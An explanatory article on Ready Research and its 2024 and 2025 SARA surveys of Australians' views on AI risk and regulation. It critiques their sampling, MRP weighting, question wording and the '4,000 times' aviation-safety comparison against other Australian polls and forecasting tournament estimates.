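# Ready Research and its surveys of Australians on AI risk

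## Ready Research and how its surveys are made

Ready Research is a small Australian group that does behavioural science, the study of why people decide and act as they do. It came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out by evidence and argument where money and effort do the most good. Many of them count advanced AI among the gravest dangers the world faces. In early 2024, the group and the University of Queensland ran the Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA), asking 1,141 adults in Australia what worried them about AI and what they wanted the government to do about it. According to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026), a second SARA surveyed 933 Australians, and its technical report is dated 26 November 2025. Noetel, a member of the group, used the second survey to argue for AI-specific laws in *Australia's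 AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026).

### Origins and people

Alexander Saeri, Peter Slattery and Michael Noetel founded the group in 2019 as a volunteer collaboration called READI. The name was short for Rapid Effective Action Development Initiative, according to Monash Lens' *SCRUB project digs deep into people's COVID-related behaviours*, a university magazine article from June 2020. A survey listing from Innovations for Poverty Action (2020), a research non-profit, gives the last word as "Institute". By December 2022, when Slattery last edited the *Ready Research* topic page on an effective altruism forum, the group had taken its present name, and the page listed research, training and communication services.

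All of them had other jobs. Saeri, a social psychologist with a doctorate from the University of Queensland, worked at BehaviourWorks Australia, a behaviour change research unit at Monash University in Melbourne. Slattery, whose doctorate is in information systems, also worked there. In 2020 Noetel was at the Australian Catholic University and Emily Grundy, the fourth regular member, was at Deakin University. Noetel has since become an associate professor of psychology at the University of Queensland. Saeri and Slattery have moved into AI risk research at MIT FutureTech, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studies trends in computing. Saeri was the public contact for SARA 2024, and Noetel has presented SARA 2025.

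Ready Research says on an undated page of its website that it has an academic arm, which Noetel leads from the University of Queensland, and a separate research consulting team. A January 2023 grant gives some idea of the scale of consulting work by people connected with the group. Longterm Wiki (2026), a site that compiles funding records, lists the grant as US$5,930 to Grundy, not to Ready Research. It paid for 16 days spent helping AI Safety Support, an organisation for people who want to work in AI safety, evaluate its impact.

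Ready Research may no longer be active under that name in 2026. Four members gave it as an affiliation in Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), *The AI Risk Repository*, a database of AI risks drawn from published classifications, and a version updated in 2025 kept it. Later publications omit the name. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, listed only MIT FutureTech, Queensland and a Boston institute. When members published a survey of AI risk experts in June 2026, UQ News' *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) credited Queensland and MIT FutureTech. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Unmitigated?*, an October study of what large companies disclose about AI risk, gives the same two affiliations for Saeri, Noetel and Slattery, and thanks Grundy for contributing. Noetel's January 2026 article on the second SARA does not mention the group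 either. None of this is an announcement that Ready Research has closed, and Slattery's own profile lists him as a current team member. Most likely, the members kept working together but began using their university affiliations instead of the volunteer group's name.

### From COVID-19 to AI

The group learned to run fast public surveys during the pandemic. In early March 2020 Slattery was co-leading Stand Against Corona, an online pledge to wash hands and stay home, which more than 2,500 people signed. The pledge was also an experiment that showed visitors differently worded appeals. Within weeks Slattery decided that governments more urgently needed to know how different parts of the public were responding to official messages. This led to the Survey of COVID-19 Responses to Understand Behaviour (SCRUB).

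Before each wave of SCRUB, the team revised the questionnaire, taking requests from policymakers. Afterwards it put the results on an open dashboard and sent officials a report. BehaviourWorks Australia's *Actionable insights* records that Monash's sustainability institute funded the second Australian wave, which ran from 21 April to 4 May 2020. The Victorian Government paid for later ones. A typical finding from the early waves was that 56 per cent of Australian respondents used COVIDSafe, the contact-tracing app, only sometimes, rarely or never. Slattery counts 21 waves over 15 months (Saeri says 18 months) and more than 50,000 completed surveys from over 40 countries, all but a few thousand of them Australian.

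Accounts differ slightly on whose project it was. Monash University's *Survey of COVID-19 Responses to Understand Behaviour (SCRUB)* says BehaviourWorks set it up, whereas Slattery describes it as a READI project funded by Monash and then the state government. Both can be true, since the same people belonged to both organisations. Documents also differ on whether SARA is a Ready Research survey or a University of Queensland one.

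SCRUB also gave the group its first data on how Australians see global catastrophic risks in general, meaning threats that could do severe damage worldwide. Grundy presented the findings in a talk, *Emily Grundy*, which EA Global (2020) posted that November. The video has no transcript, and the organisers' announcement gives no sample size or percentages, so it provides no baseline for the later answers about AI.

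The group's early work was mostly about ordinary ways of doing good, and AI was not yet its main subject. Members reviewed research on what makes people give to charity and what leads them to eat fewer animal products. The charity research fed a database of just under 1,000 references, which Slattery's *Announcing and seeking feedback on the READI philanthropy database project* offered to fundraisers. The group turned to AI in late 2022. Between November 2022 and March 2023, Slattery published a three-part series on how to build up the AI safety community. Saeri's *Concrete actions to improve AI governance: the behaviour science approach* appeared in December 2022, and Grundy's *Why people want to work on AI safety (but don't)* followed in January 2023. Saeri argued that advanced AI brings both large opportunities and large risks, that much depends on decisions particular people make, and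 that behavioural science has tools for improving decisions. A survey of the public is one of those tools, if the aim is to show politicians what voters expect of them.

SARA 2024 followed about a year later. Noetel estimated that it took three people roughly two weeks of full-time work, and said that running it in another country would take little more because the analysis was already written as code.

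### Money and affiliations

The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to strengthen the effective altruism movement, paid for SARA 2024. Noetel describes himself as chair and director of Effective Altruism Australia, a charity that Slattery helped set up. Slattery has also organised effective altruism groups in Sydney and Ireland. Members have also recently received money from outside the movement, when the Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded their October 2026 study of company disclosures and reviewed its design.

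These ties don't make any of the percentages wrong. The university's ethics committee approved the 2024 project, and a commercial panel company supplied the respondents. But prior conviction can influence which risks the researchers list, which trade-offs they ask people to weigh, and which results they put at the top of the summary. Those choices deserve the closest scrutiny because the funder and several of the researchers belong to a movement in which extinction from AI is a familiar worry.

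### From a panel to a population

The University of Queensland ran the SARA survey on Qualtrics, a web survey platform, between 18 January and 5 February 2024. Respondents came from the Online Research Unit's online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for small rewards. The company invites some of them to take a survey and receives their answers within days.

Without quotas, such a sample would fill up with whoever answers fastest. Quota sampling prevents this by giving each group the same share of places as it has in the population. If a fifth of adults live in Queensland, 200 places in a sample of 1,000 go to Queenslanders, and the survey closes to other Queenslanders once those are full. SARA 2024 had quotas for gender, age group and state or territory, but not for education, so graduates could take far more than their share of places.

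The team used multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP) to adjust for what the quotas missed. MRP estimates opinion in each demographic group, then combines the estimates, weighting each group by its share of the population.

The difficulty in the first step is that the groups are tiny. Take two sexes, eight states and territories, and suppose six age bands and five levels of education. That makes 480 combinations, and 1,141 people spread over them come to between two and three each. Nobody can read the opinion of, say, young male graduates in Tasmania off two questionnaires. The multilevel regression gets round this by letting groups borrow from one another. It estimates how far each age band, state and education level tends to sit above or below the average, and builds the estimate for a combination out of those parts. It also distrusts small numbers. In the simplest version of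 the idea, the estimate for a group is a blend,

$$\text{estimate} = w \times (\text{group's own average}) + (1-w) \times (\text{overall average}), \qquad w = \frac{n}{n+k},$$

where $n$ is the number of respondents in the group and $k$ is larger when groups differ little from each other compared with the spread of opinion inside them. Say $k$ is 20, the overall average is 50 per cent and 80 per cent of some group agrees. If the group has only 5 respondents, $w$ is 0.2 and the estimate is 56 per cent. With 180 respondents $w$ is 0.9 and the estimate is 77 per cent, because now there is enough evidence to believe that the group really is different.

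The second step, poststratification, needs only a census table. If $N_j$ is the number of people in group $j$ and $\hat\theta_j$ is the estimated share of that group holding the opinion, then the estimate for the whole population is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_j N_j\,\hat\theta_j}{\sum_j N_j}.$$

The overall estimate is the sum of each group's size times its estimated opinion, divided by the total population. SARA 2024 took its group sizes from the 2021 Census, by sex, age, state or territory, and education, so this step accounts for education.

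To see the effect, imagine a town of 1,000 adults, 100 of whom answer a panel survey on whether they support a new law. Graduates make up a larger share of those 100 than of the town. For simplicity, assume the model leaves each group's average unchanged.

| Group | Adults in the town | People in the sample | Estimated support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No qualification after school | 400 | 20 | 80% |
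| Vocational qualification | 300 | 30 | 70% |
| University degree | 300 | 50 | 50% |

The raw sample has 16 + 21 + 25 = 62 supporters, or 62 per cent. Poststratification gives (400 × 0.8 + 300 × 0.7 + 300 × 0.5) ÷ 1,000, or 68 per cent. The six-point difference comes entirely from giving people without qualifications their proper weight.

### What the margin of error leaves out

Even a perfect sample would wobble from one draw to the next. For a simple random sample, in which every adult has the same chance of selection, the usual 95 per cent margin of error on a share $p$ is

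$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The margin of error is widest when opinion splits evenly ($p = 0.5$), at about ±2.9 percentage points for the 1,141 people in SARA 2024 and ±3.2 for the 933 in SARA 2025. For results near 90 per cent, it falls to about ±1.7 points in the larger survey. It is much wider for subgroups, and would be nearly ±10 points for 100 respondents from one state. Comparing the two surveys combines their errors, so a change of less than about 4.3 points on an evenly split question could easily be due to chance.

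But a panel is not a simple random sample, because most Australians have never joined one and so have no chance of selection. Those who do join are online, can read the questionnaire's language, and are willing to answer questions for a small reward. They probably differ from other Australians in their feelings about technology, though it is hard to say in which direction. They may be more comfortable with AI, or they may have read more alarming things about it. The margins above therefore cover only random sampling error, and the real uncertainty is larger by an amount that nobody can calculate from the survey itself.

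MRP corrects for differences between the panel and the population that show up in the census. If the panel has too few older people, or too few without degrees, MRP gives those groups their census share. But it assumes that within each group, the people who answered think like the people who didn't. In the town example, if the 20 panel members without qualifications were unusual, and true support among everyone in that group were 60 per cent instead of 80, real support in the town would be 60 per cent. The adjusted figure would still be 68, further off than the raw 62, because the weighting doubled the influence of the unrepresentative members. That is an extreme case, and adjusting is usually better than not adjusting. But the result still depends heavily on this assumption, and the census table doesn't include trust in institutions or interest in technology, the traits most likely to matter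 for a survey on AI.

Weighting also can't correct inaccurate answers. Some respondents click through without reading. Others have never thought about the subject and give an opinion only because they are asked for one, as they almost have to when a question offers two options and no "don't know". If a question's wording shifts everyone's answer ten points towards worry, the average will overstate worry by ten points, even if the sample is perfectly balanced.

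## The 2024 survey of Australians on AI risk

Saeri, Noetel and research officer Jess Graham wrote up SARA 2024 three times. The fullest account is a technical report, which the Australian Institute of Criminology cites in *Perceived risk of victimisation by artificial intelligence enabled crimes*. They also published a short briefing and *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024), an article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. The results that follow come from the briefing and the article, which mostly paraphrase the questions and round the percentages. The exact wording matters because neither the quotas nor MRP can correct for a leading question.

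### Worries and priorities

SARA 2024 listed 14 possible bad outcomes from AI and asked people how concerned they were about each. They were most concerned about AI systems acting in ways that aren't safe, trustworthy or in line with human values. Other leading worries were AI taking jobs, helping with cyber attacks, operating lethal weapons and malfunctioning inside critical infrastructure. People were least concerned about AI-assisted surveillance and about bias or discrimination in AI decisions.

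The top item, "unsafe" AI, is much broader than the rest. A weapon that picks the wrong target is unsafe, and so is a faulty control system in a power station, so anyone worried about either has a reason to worry about "unsafe" AI as well. Its first place is therefore expected. The low ranking of surveillance and bias is more informative, because they are specific harms that ranked below other specific harms. Respondents could still be very concerned about the items ranked last of the 14, and the summaries give no percentages for any item.

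Respondents were split on AI in general. Four in ten supported its development and three in ten opposed it. Four in ten expected AI to do more good than harm, and four in ten expected more harm than good.

The survey also asked people to choose from a list what the government's top three priorities on AI should be. They most often chose "preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI". At least a quarter chose each of five others: safety audits before release, making companies liable for harm, preventing human extinction, reducing job losses, and making sure people know when AI has produced something. A quarter is a low threshold when each person has three choices. If the list had twelve options, random choices would give each option about 25 per cent.

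The top-ranked option is also hard to interpret. The summaries give no threshold for "catastrophic", and "dangerous" could cover anything from a car crash to a war. Extinction was a separate option and ranked lower. The result supports the claim that Australians want the government to put safety first, and Noetel and colleagues can fairly say that people ranked it above "bringing the benefits of AI to everyone". It doesn't show that most respondents were thinking of human extinction.

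### Support for government action

The briefing and the article mostly agree on policy, but differ in two places.

| Proposal | Briefing | Article |
|---|---|---|
| A new national regulator for AI | 9 in 10 | 86% |
| Australia leading international work on AI governance | 8 in 10 | 9 in 10 |
| A six-month pause in AI development | Not mentioned | Two-thirds |
| Treating AI risk as a global priority | 8 in 10, for *extinction* risk | 80%, for *catastrophic* risks |

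The difference over leadership is probably due to rounding, since a figure near 85 per cent could round to either "8 in 10" or "9 in 10".

The difference between extinction and catastrophe matters more, because a disaster can kill millions without ending humanity. The question most likely used the word "extinction", since the briefing's version closely follows a one-sentence statement that many prominent AI scientists signed in May 2023. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reproduces it: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. If the word was "extinction", the article's looser version does little harm, because people who want to prevent extinction presumably want to prevent lesser catastrophes too. If it was "catastrophic", the briefing overstates what people agreed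 to.

One reader of the briefing, commenting on an effective altruism forum, was confused that Australians could want so much regulation, including a pause, and still "mostly support" AI. In fact, only four in ten supported AI development. If two-thirds backed a pause, as few as about 7 per cent of the population could hold both views. At least 26 per cent must have supported AI development and also wanted a regulator, since 86 per cent wanted one, but these views are compatible, just as people can take medicines and want them tested. The survey likened the proposed regulator to the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines in Australia. Noetel replied with the analogy that Australians support buying nuclear-powered submarines and also support a ban on nuclear weapons.

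### Extinction

About one in three people thought it at least "moderately likely" that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. Australians ranked AI third among possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear war and climate change but ahead of a pandemic or an asteroid.

These results are consistent with the 80 per cent figure because people can want governments to prevent something without thinking it likely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could easily call preventing it a global priority, and most people who agreed with the priority statement evidently did not think AI extinction even moderately likely.

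It is unclear what probability respondents meant by "moderately likely". Some may have meant 5 per cent and others 50. The one-in-three figure shows that a sizeable minority don't dismiss the idea, but it can't be converted into the public's estimate of the risk.

### Did the survey draw out more concern than people feel?

The same forum reader "mildly" worried that it had, because the answers looked surprisingly close to the views of people who specialise in existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). Noetel was less surprised. He said the public had also given a high estimate of the danger from AI, 5 per cent, in surveys connected with the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise. He added that most people, himself included, are poor at judging probabilities between 0.001 and 10 per cent.

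That is a weak defence, because two surveys can both overstate concern. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that, in the tournament's own public survey, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million when the question asked for odds instead of percentages. The two versions also used different example probabilities, so either change might explain the drop. An institute employee wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. SARA 2024 used words instead of numbers, so the finding doesn't transfer directly, but it suggests that many people have no settled view on the probability of extinction and that the form of the question influences their answers.

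The ranking of causes, however, is some evidence that respondents gave their own opinions, at least on that question. If they had simply repeated the researchers' outlook, AI should have come first and climate change well down. The philosopher Toby Ord, an influential figure in effective altruism, put the existential risk over a century at 10 per cent from AI and 0.1 per cent from nuclear war. The Australians in the survey ranked both nuclear war and climate change ahead of AI.

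More importantly, Noetel conceded that he didn't know whether the answers would have changed if the survey had made the trade-offs more salient, for instance by telling people what they would lose under a policy that put risk first. This limits what the support for a regulator and a pause can show. A regulator costs money and may delay useful products, and a pause might give an advantage to countries that don't join it. People tend to like a proposal when they hear only its benefits, and the article describes the pause as a way "to allow regulators to catch up". If the question also used that phrase, it gave respondents only a reason to support the pause. SARA 2025 presented respondents with trade-offs.

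Agreement bias could also have raised the figures. The psychologist Jon Krosnick defined it as "the tendency to endorse any assertion made in a question, regardless of its content", and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites his estimate that the effect is around 10 per cent. If it added ten points to each of SARA 2024's policy results, removing it would reduce support for a regulator from 86 to 76 per cent, agreement with the global priority statement from 80 to 70, and support for a pause from about 67 to 57. All three would still have majority support, though support for a pause would no longer look overwhelming. Agreement bias is less of a problem for the extinction estimate, because people were asked how likely extinction was.

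Question order and wording could add to it. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) lists both among the known weaknesses of surveys. The summaries don't give the question order for SARA 2024, but if the questions about 14 possible harms came before those about regulation, people answered the regulation questions with those harms fresh in mind.

The wording of the global priority question is also a difficulty, because it came from a statement that its backers wanted as many people as possible to sign. The question names no policy or trade-off and places AI beside two dangers that almost everyone takes seriously. This makes it easy to agree with, so the 80 per cent is best read as very wide acceptance of a mild statement. Agreeing would be easier still if the question mentioned the signatories. The briefing's statement that Australians "agree with AI experts, technology leaders, and world political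 leaders" may mean that it did, or may be only a gloss. The experts themselves are far apart. *Why do Experts Disagree* contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks it effectively zero.

### Other Australian polls

A poll can't confirm another poll's percentage if the questions are worded differently. If one survey finds 80 per cent and another 25, both figures may be accurate for the question used. Other polls can still show whether opinion leans the same way when someone else writes the question and recruits the respondents. Repeating the same question can show whether opinion has changed.

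The closest match to a SARA 2024 result comes from a poll by the Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank in Sydney. The institute asks whether the potential benefits of AI to society outweigh the potential risks, or the reverse. According to its *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 52 per cent said in 2024 that the risks outweighed the benefits, and 45 per cent said the reverse. SARA 2024 found an even split between good and harm, with about two in ten people choosing neither. The results are close, given the rounding and the different questions.

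That is reassuring about SARA 2024's sample, because the Lowy poll recruits people in a better way. The Lowy Institute (2026) uses Life in Australia, which recruits its members at random by telephone or address instead of letting volunteers sign up, and describes it as the country's only online panel of this kind. Most people refuse, however, and the 2026 poll's response rate was 2.6 per cent after counting refusals and dropouts. The two methods gave similar answers despite their different flaws.

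The Lowy poll surveyed 2,013 adults in March 2026 and found that the share choosing the risks had risen 12 points to 64 per cent. The wording was the same and the margin of error was about 2.2 points, so the rise is very unlikely to be chance. SARA 2024 is therefore out of date as a measure of public opinion and probably understates current pessimism about AI.

The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found that only 46 per cent thought the risks outweighed the benefits, 18 points fewer than in the Lowy poll. The campaign's survey ran from 20 to 28 January (Calabrese 2026, *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first*), about five weeks before Lowy's began, and opinion can hardly have moved that much in between. The gap most likely arose because the campaign's poll offered a middle answer, whereas Lowy's offered two sides and almost everybody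 picked one.

The best comparison on extinction is with polls by the company Roy Morgan, which asked people by text message whether they believed that AI "presents a risk of human extinction" within 20 years. *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems* (2023) reports that 20 per cent of 1,481 people said yes in August 2023. Roy Morgan ran that poll with the Campaign for AI Safety, an association that wants tighter regulation. *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that the figure was 25 per cent of 3,543 people in October 2025. Sampling error on the change is about 2.5 points, so the rise is probably real. Only the first poll included 16- and 17-year-olds, but they are too small a group to account for the rise.

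SARA 2024's figure of one in three is higher than Roy Morgan's, and some of the gap makes sense because SARA 2024 asked about 50 years and Roy Morgan about 20. But the wording should have made Roy Morgan's figure the higher one, because a 1 per cent chance "presents a risk" without being "moderately likely". Perhaps Roy Morgan's yes-or-no question made people commit themselves, while SARA 2024's scale let undecided people choose a middle option. In both polls, a substantial minority of Australians took extinction from AI seriously, but most didn't expect it.

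Roy Morgan also asked whether AI creates more problems than it solves, and dealt with agreement bias by giving half the sample the opposite statement. Say a share $p$ really thinks that AI creates more problems, and the bias adds $b$ to agreement with any statement. In the first half of the sample, $p + b$ agree that AI creates more problems. In the other half, $1 - p + b$ agree that it *solves* more, which leaves $p - b$ disagreeing. The average of the two halves is

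$$\frac{(p+b)+(p-b)}{2} = p,$$

and the bias cancels out. On this measure 57 per cent were negative about AI in 2023 and 65 per cent in 2025. So the pessimism doesn't come from people's habit of saying yes. Neither summary of SARA 2024 mentions reversed wording, and Roy Morgan didn't reverse its extinction question.

Respondents to the poll then explained their answers in their own words. In 2025 those who thought AI created more problems mentioned lost thinking skills and creativity most often (20 per cent), then wrong answers, environmental harm, misinformation and job losses. In 2023 the main reasons were job losses, the need for regulation and misuse. Extinction was not among the leading reasons in either year. This suggests that catastrophe came top in SARA 2024 partly because it was on the list, although people may well have worries they don't mention first, and a question about "problems"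 prompts everyday examples.

The Australian National University's survey is the strongest support for SARA 2024's findings on misuse. For *No worries?*, Medcalf, Wilford and colleagues (2026) asked 6,049 people in July 2025 to rate 15 threats to Australia over the next ten years. AI-enabled attacks came first, with 77 per cent calling them a major or moderate threat, compared with about 60 per cent for a global pandemic. The figure was 74 per cent in November 2024, but the answer scale was labelled differently then, so the small rise is weak evidence that concern grew.

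The full item was "Use of artificial intelligence to attack Australian people or businesses". It describes criminals or hostile states using AI as a tool, and people in the university's focus groups tended to treat AI and cyber threats as one subject. In February 2026, Medcalf and colleagues asked about a major cyberattack without mentioning AI, and 78 per cent of respondents rated it a major or moderate threat. The survey therefore supports the high ranking of cyber attacks in SARA 2024, but it is not evidence of whether Australians fear extinction or AI systems that act against human values.

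The polls seem to conflict on surveillance. It ranked near the bottom of SARA 2024's list, but in the Australian Institute of Criminology's survey the use of AI to track people's location was among the greatest concerns, and half of respondents were worried about it. The institute asked about AI-enabled crime and the harm people feared for themselves. Someone can think that a stalker with a tracking app is the most likely danger to them personally and that autonomous weapons are a worse danger to the country. SARA 2024's ranking is therefore not evidence that Australians are unconcerned about surveillance.

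## The 2025 survey and the comparison with aviation safety

SARA 2025 asked what people would give up for safety, which SARA 2024 had not asked. Noetel's article and the University of Queensland's notice give the sample size, 933, but no fieldwork dates or recruitment method, and they mostly paraphrase the questions. The results were out by 25 November 2025, a day before the date on the technical report, because a press release of 25 November from the campaign coalition Australians for AI Safety, *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), cited findings from "this month". The release calls SARA 2025 a University of Queensland survey led by Noetel. Ready Research is not mentioned in the article, the notice or the release.

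None of the published 2024 results are directly comparable with the headline results of 2025, so the two surveys can't show whether opinion has changed.

### Trust and regulation

Only 23 per cent of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. In another survey, reported in *ACAPS 2026 Infographics* (2026) by the national privacy regulator, OAIC, 4 per cent trusted AI companies, the same share as trusted data brokers. People answering a privacy survey were probably thinking about their personal data, which may explain much of the gap. Trust is low in both surveys, but each percentage is hard to interpret without the question that was asked.

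SARA 2025 also asked what stops people using AI. Privacy concerns came first, at 57 per cent, and 32 per cent chose "I don't trust the companies making AI". Noetel concludes that lack of trust holds back adoption and that over-regulation doesn't. The first conclusion is reasonable, although two-thirds of respondents did not choose distrust of the companies. The second doesn't follow from the answers to this question. If regulation slowed adoption, it would do so mainly by delaying products, raising their prices or keeping them off the market, and few users would know that a rule was the cause.

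Nine in ten said these safeguards would increase their trust: mandatory safety testing of the most advanced systems, independent audits, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. According to Australians for AI Safety, 90 per cent would trust AI more if Australia had an AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI and advises on its risks. Respondents can easily say yes to such questions because the safeguards require nothing of them, and a move from no trust to very little counts the same as a move to complete trust.

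Other surveys found the same pattern with somewhat lower figures. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025 for Melbourne Business School's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Among the Australians, 83 per cent said they would be more willing to trust AI systems with assurances such as accuracy monitoring. The Tech Policy Design Institute asked more than 2,300 Australians about use instead of trust, and 70 per cent said they would use AI more if strong rules were in place (Lagonsin, *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide*, 2026). These are all people's predictions about themselves, and their actual behaviour could be quite different.

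In SARA 2025, 83 per cent of respondents thought AI regulation already lagged behind the technology. When asked to choose, 74 per cent worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26 per cent that it would regulate too much. Most respondents (72 per cent) wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation.

### What a forced choice does to the figures

The 74 and 26 per cent add up to 100 because respondents could not answer "about right" or "don't know". Suppose half of them had no real worry about either too little or too much regulation and, when made to choose, split the same way as everyone else. Then 37 per cent would have been worried about too little regulation and 13 per cent about too much, but the survey result would still have been 74 and 26. The share firmly worried about each could be anything up to the reported figure.

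The Safe AI Campaign's January 2026 poll of 2,010 people shows that this is a practical problem. When respondents could choose between strict, balanced and minimal regulation, the balanced approach was the most popular. Without that option, 69 per cent chose strict rules. Because strict rules didn't come first originally, at most half of respondents can have chosen them, so at least 19 of those 69 percentage points came from people who had preferred something else. The campaign could truthfully report either that Australians prefer a balanced approach or that more than two-thirds want strict rules.

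The three-way version isn't neutral either. Few people would call their own opinion unbalanced, so the middle label probably attracted some who would have supported quite demanding rules. The forced version shows which way people lean when they have to choose, which is useful to a government deciding between two bills. It doesn't show how much they care or whether they would object to a compromise.

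Forced-choice questions also work well for tracking opinion, provided the wording stays the same. The Lowy Institute, for example, asks whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits and offers only two options. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reports that 65 per cent chose the risks in November 2026, one point more than in March and 13 points more than in 2024. The lack of a middle option partly accounts for the level of concern, but not for its rise since 2024.

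The Melbourne–KPMG study did not make people choose between too much and too little regulation. Melbourne Business School reports that 77 per cent of Australians agreed that AI regulation is necessary, and only 30 per cent thought current laws and safeguards adequate to make AI use safe. That supports the direction of SARA 2025's results. But 90 per cent were unaware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in Australia. Few of the 83 per cent in SARA 2025 who thought regulation was lagging can therefore have compared the rules with the technology, and most were probably giving a general impression.

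### Trade-offs

SARA 2024 found that two-thirds of respondents supported a six-month pause, but as far as its summaries show, the question mentioned no downside. In SARA 2025, 80 per cent supported delaying advanced AI by ten years if this would cut catastrophic risk from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and a majority still supported a delay of 50 years. Half would not accept a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, even if AI would solve climate change and add 20 years to people's lives.

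This is better evidence than a bare question about a pause, because people knew that safety would mean a delay. It partly answers the criticism Noetel had conceded in 2024. Still, respondents had to assume that the risk was 5 per cent and that the delay would work. Their answers show what they would choose under those assumptions, but not whether they believe the risk is 5 per cent, or whether they would back a real delay that might achieve nothing because other countries kept going.

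A delay is also a loss only to people who want the product. Three in ten respondents to SARA 2024 opposed developing AI at all, and for them a 50-year delay is close to a benefit. The 80 per cent therefore probably includes both people who would make a sacrifice for safety and people who felt they were giving up nothing.

The question about climate change and longer lives is harder to dismiss in this way, because almost everybody wants those benefits. From a purely selfish point of view, the offer is very good. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a person with 40 years left to live would lose 0.4 years on average from a 1 per cent risk, and would gain 20. Those who refused may have doubted that AI could deliver the benefits, or may have thought it wrong to gamble with other people's lives, including those of future generations. About half of respondents refused, with a sampling error of roughly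 three points either way, so the survey can't establish that most Australians would turn the offer down.

### Where the figure of 4,000 comes from

Noetel combines a survey result with forecasts from elsewhere. In the survey, 94 per cent of respondents expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of dying on a flight at 1 in 30 million, or about 150 deaths a year. These figures are consistent, as they imply about 4.5 billion passenger journeys a year, which is close to the world total. According to the article, expert assessments of AI risk are at least 4,000 times higher than the aviation risk, and AI experts' own assessments are 30,000 times higher.

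Neither the article nor the university's notice includes the calculation, so the one below is a reconstruction. Its forecasts come from the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

The tournament brought together specialists in particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods, usually up to two years. They forecast the chance of various disasters, argued with one another, and could revise their answers. The institute paid bonuses for persuading others, but few people changed their minds. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20 per cent, and of human extinction at 6 per cent. The median superforecaster's estimates were 9 per cent and 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed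 most about AI.

A catastrophe in the tournament meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. That is at least 800 million people out of 8 billion. If $p_c$ is the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and $p_e$ the chance of extinction from AI, the expected number of deaths per year over 75 years is

$$D = \frac{p_c \times 800\text{ million} + p_e \times 8\text{ billion}}{75}.$$

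"Expected" here means the number of deaths multiplied by the chance that they happen. Dividing $D$ by 150 gives the comparison with aviation.

| | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% | 12% |
| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Expected deaths, catastrophe | 16.8 million | 96 million |
| Expected deaths, extinction | 30.4 million | 240 million |
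| Expected deaths per year | 629,000 | 4.48 million |
| Multiple of aviation deaths | 4,200 | 29,900 |

Both results are so close to Noetel's that he very likely did something similar. His article's opening comparison of the risk to five Dreamliners crashing every day also fits. At 629,000 deaths a year, about 1,720 people would die each day, or 345 per plane, which is roughly a full load for the largest Dreamliner.

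If this is the source, Noetel's description of the forecasters is partly wrong. He attributes a range of 2 to 12 per cent for catastrophic risk to people with "proven track records in rigorous prediction tournaments". That describes the superforecasters, who gave the low estimate, but the high estimate came from specialists who qualified through their knowledge of AI.

### How well the comparison holds up

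The reconstruction counts some deaths twice. Extinction is also a catastrophe by the tournament's definition, so the 2.1 per cent chance of catastrophe already includes the 0.38 per cent chance of extinction. Counting each disaster once lowers the multiples only slightly, to about 3,900 and 27,700.

Extinction matters much more, accounting for 64 per cent of the superforecasters' expected deaths and 71 per cent of the specialists', although both groups thought it much less likely than a catastrophe that some people survive. Without extinction, the multiples fall to about 1,200 and 6,400. So most of the headline number depends on a probability below half a per cent for an event with no precedent.

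People are bad at estimating such probabilities, and the tournament's public survey got a far lower answer when it asked for odds instead of percentages. A reader of the institute's announcement asked whether specialists' estimates might also shrink. An institute employee thought the effect would be smaller for specialists, since most had already formed a view, but the tournament hadn't tested this. The public's answer of 1 in 15 million, used alone in the formula, gives about seven expected deaths a year, which would make AI safer than flying.

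The experts who stayed to the end of the tournament may also have been unusually worried about AI. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out. However, another reader pointed out that some forecasting groups with especially strong recent records, including Samotsvety and Metaculus, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster did.

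Some of the simplifications make the multiple too low. The formula assumes that a catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly 10 per cent of humanity, which is the minimum. It also uses medians, while expected deaths depend on the mean, and a few forecasters with very high estimates would pull the mean up.

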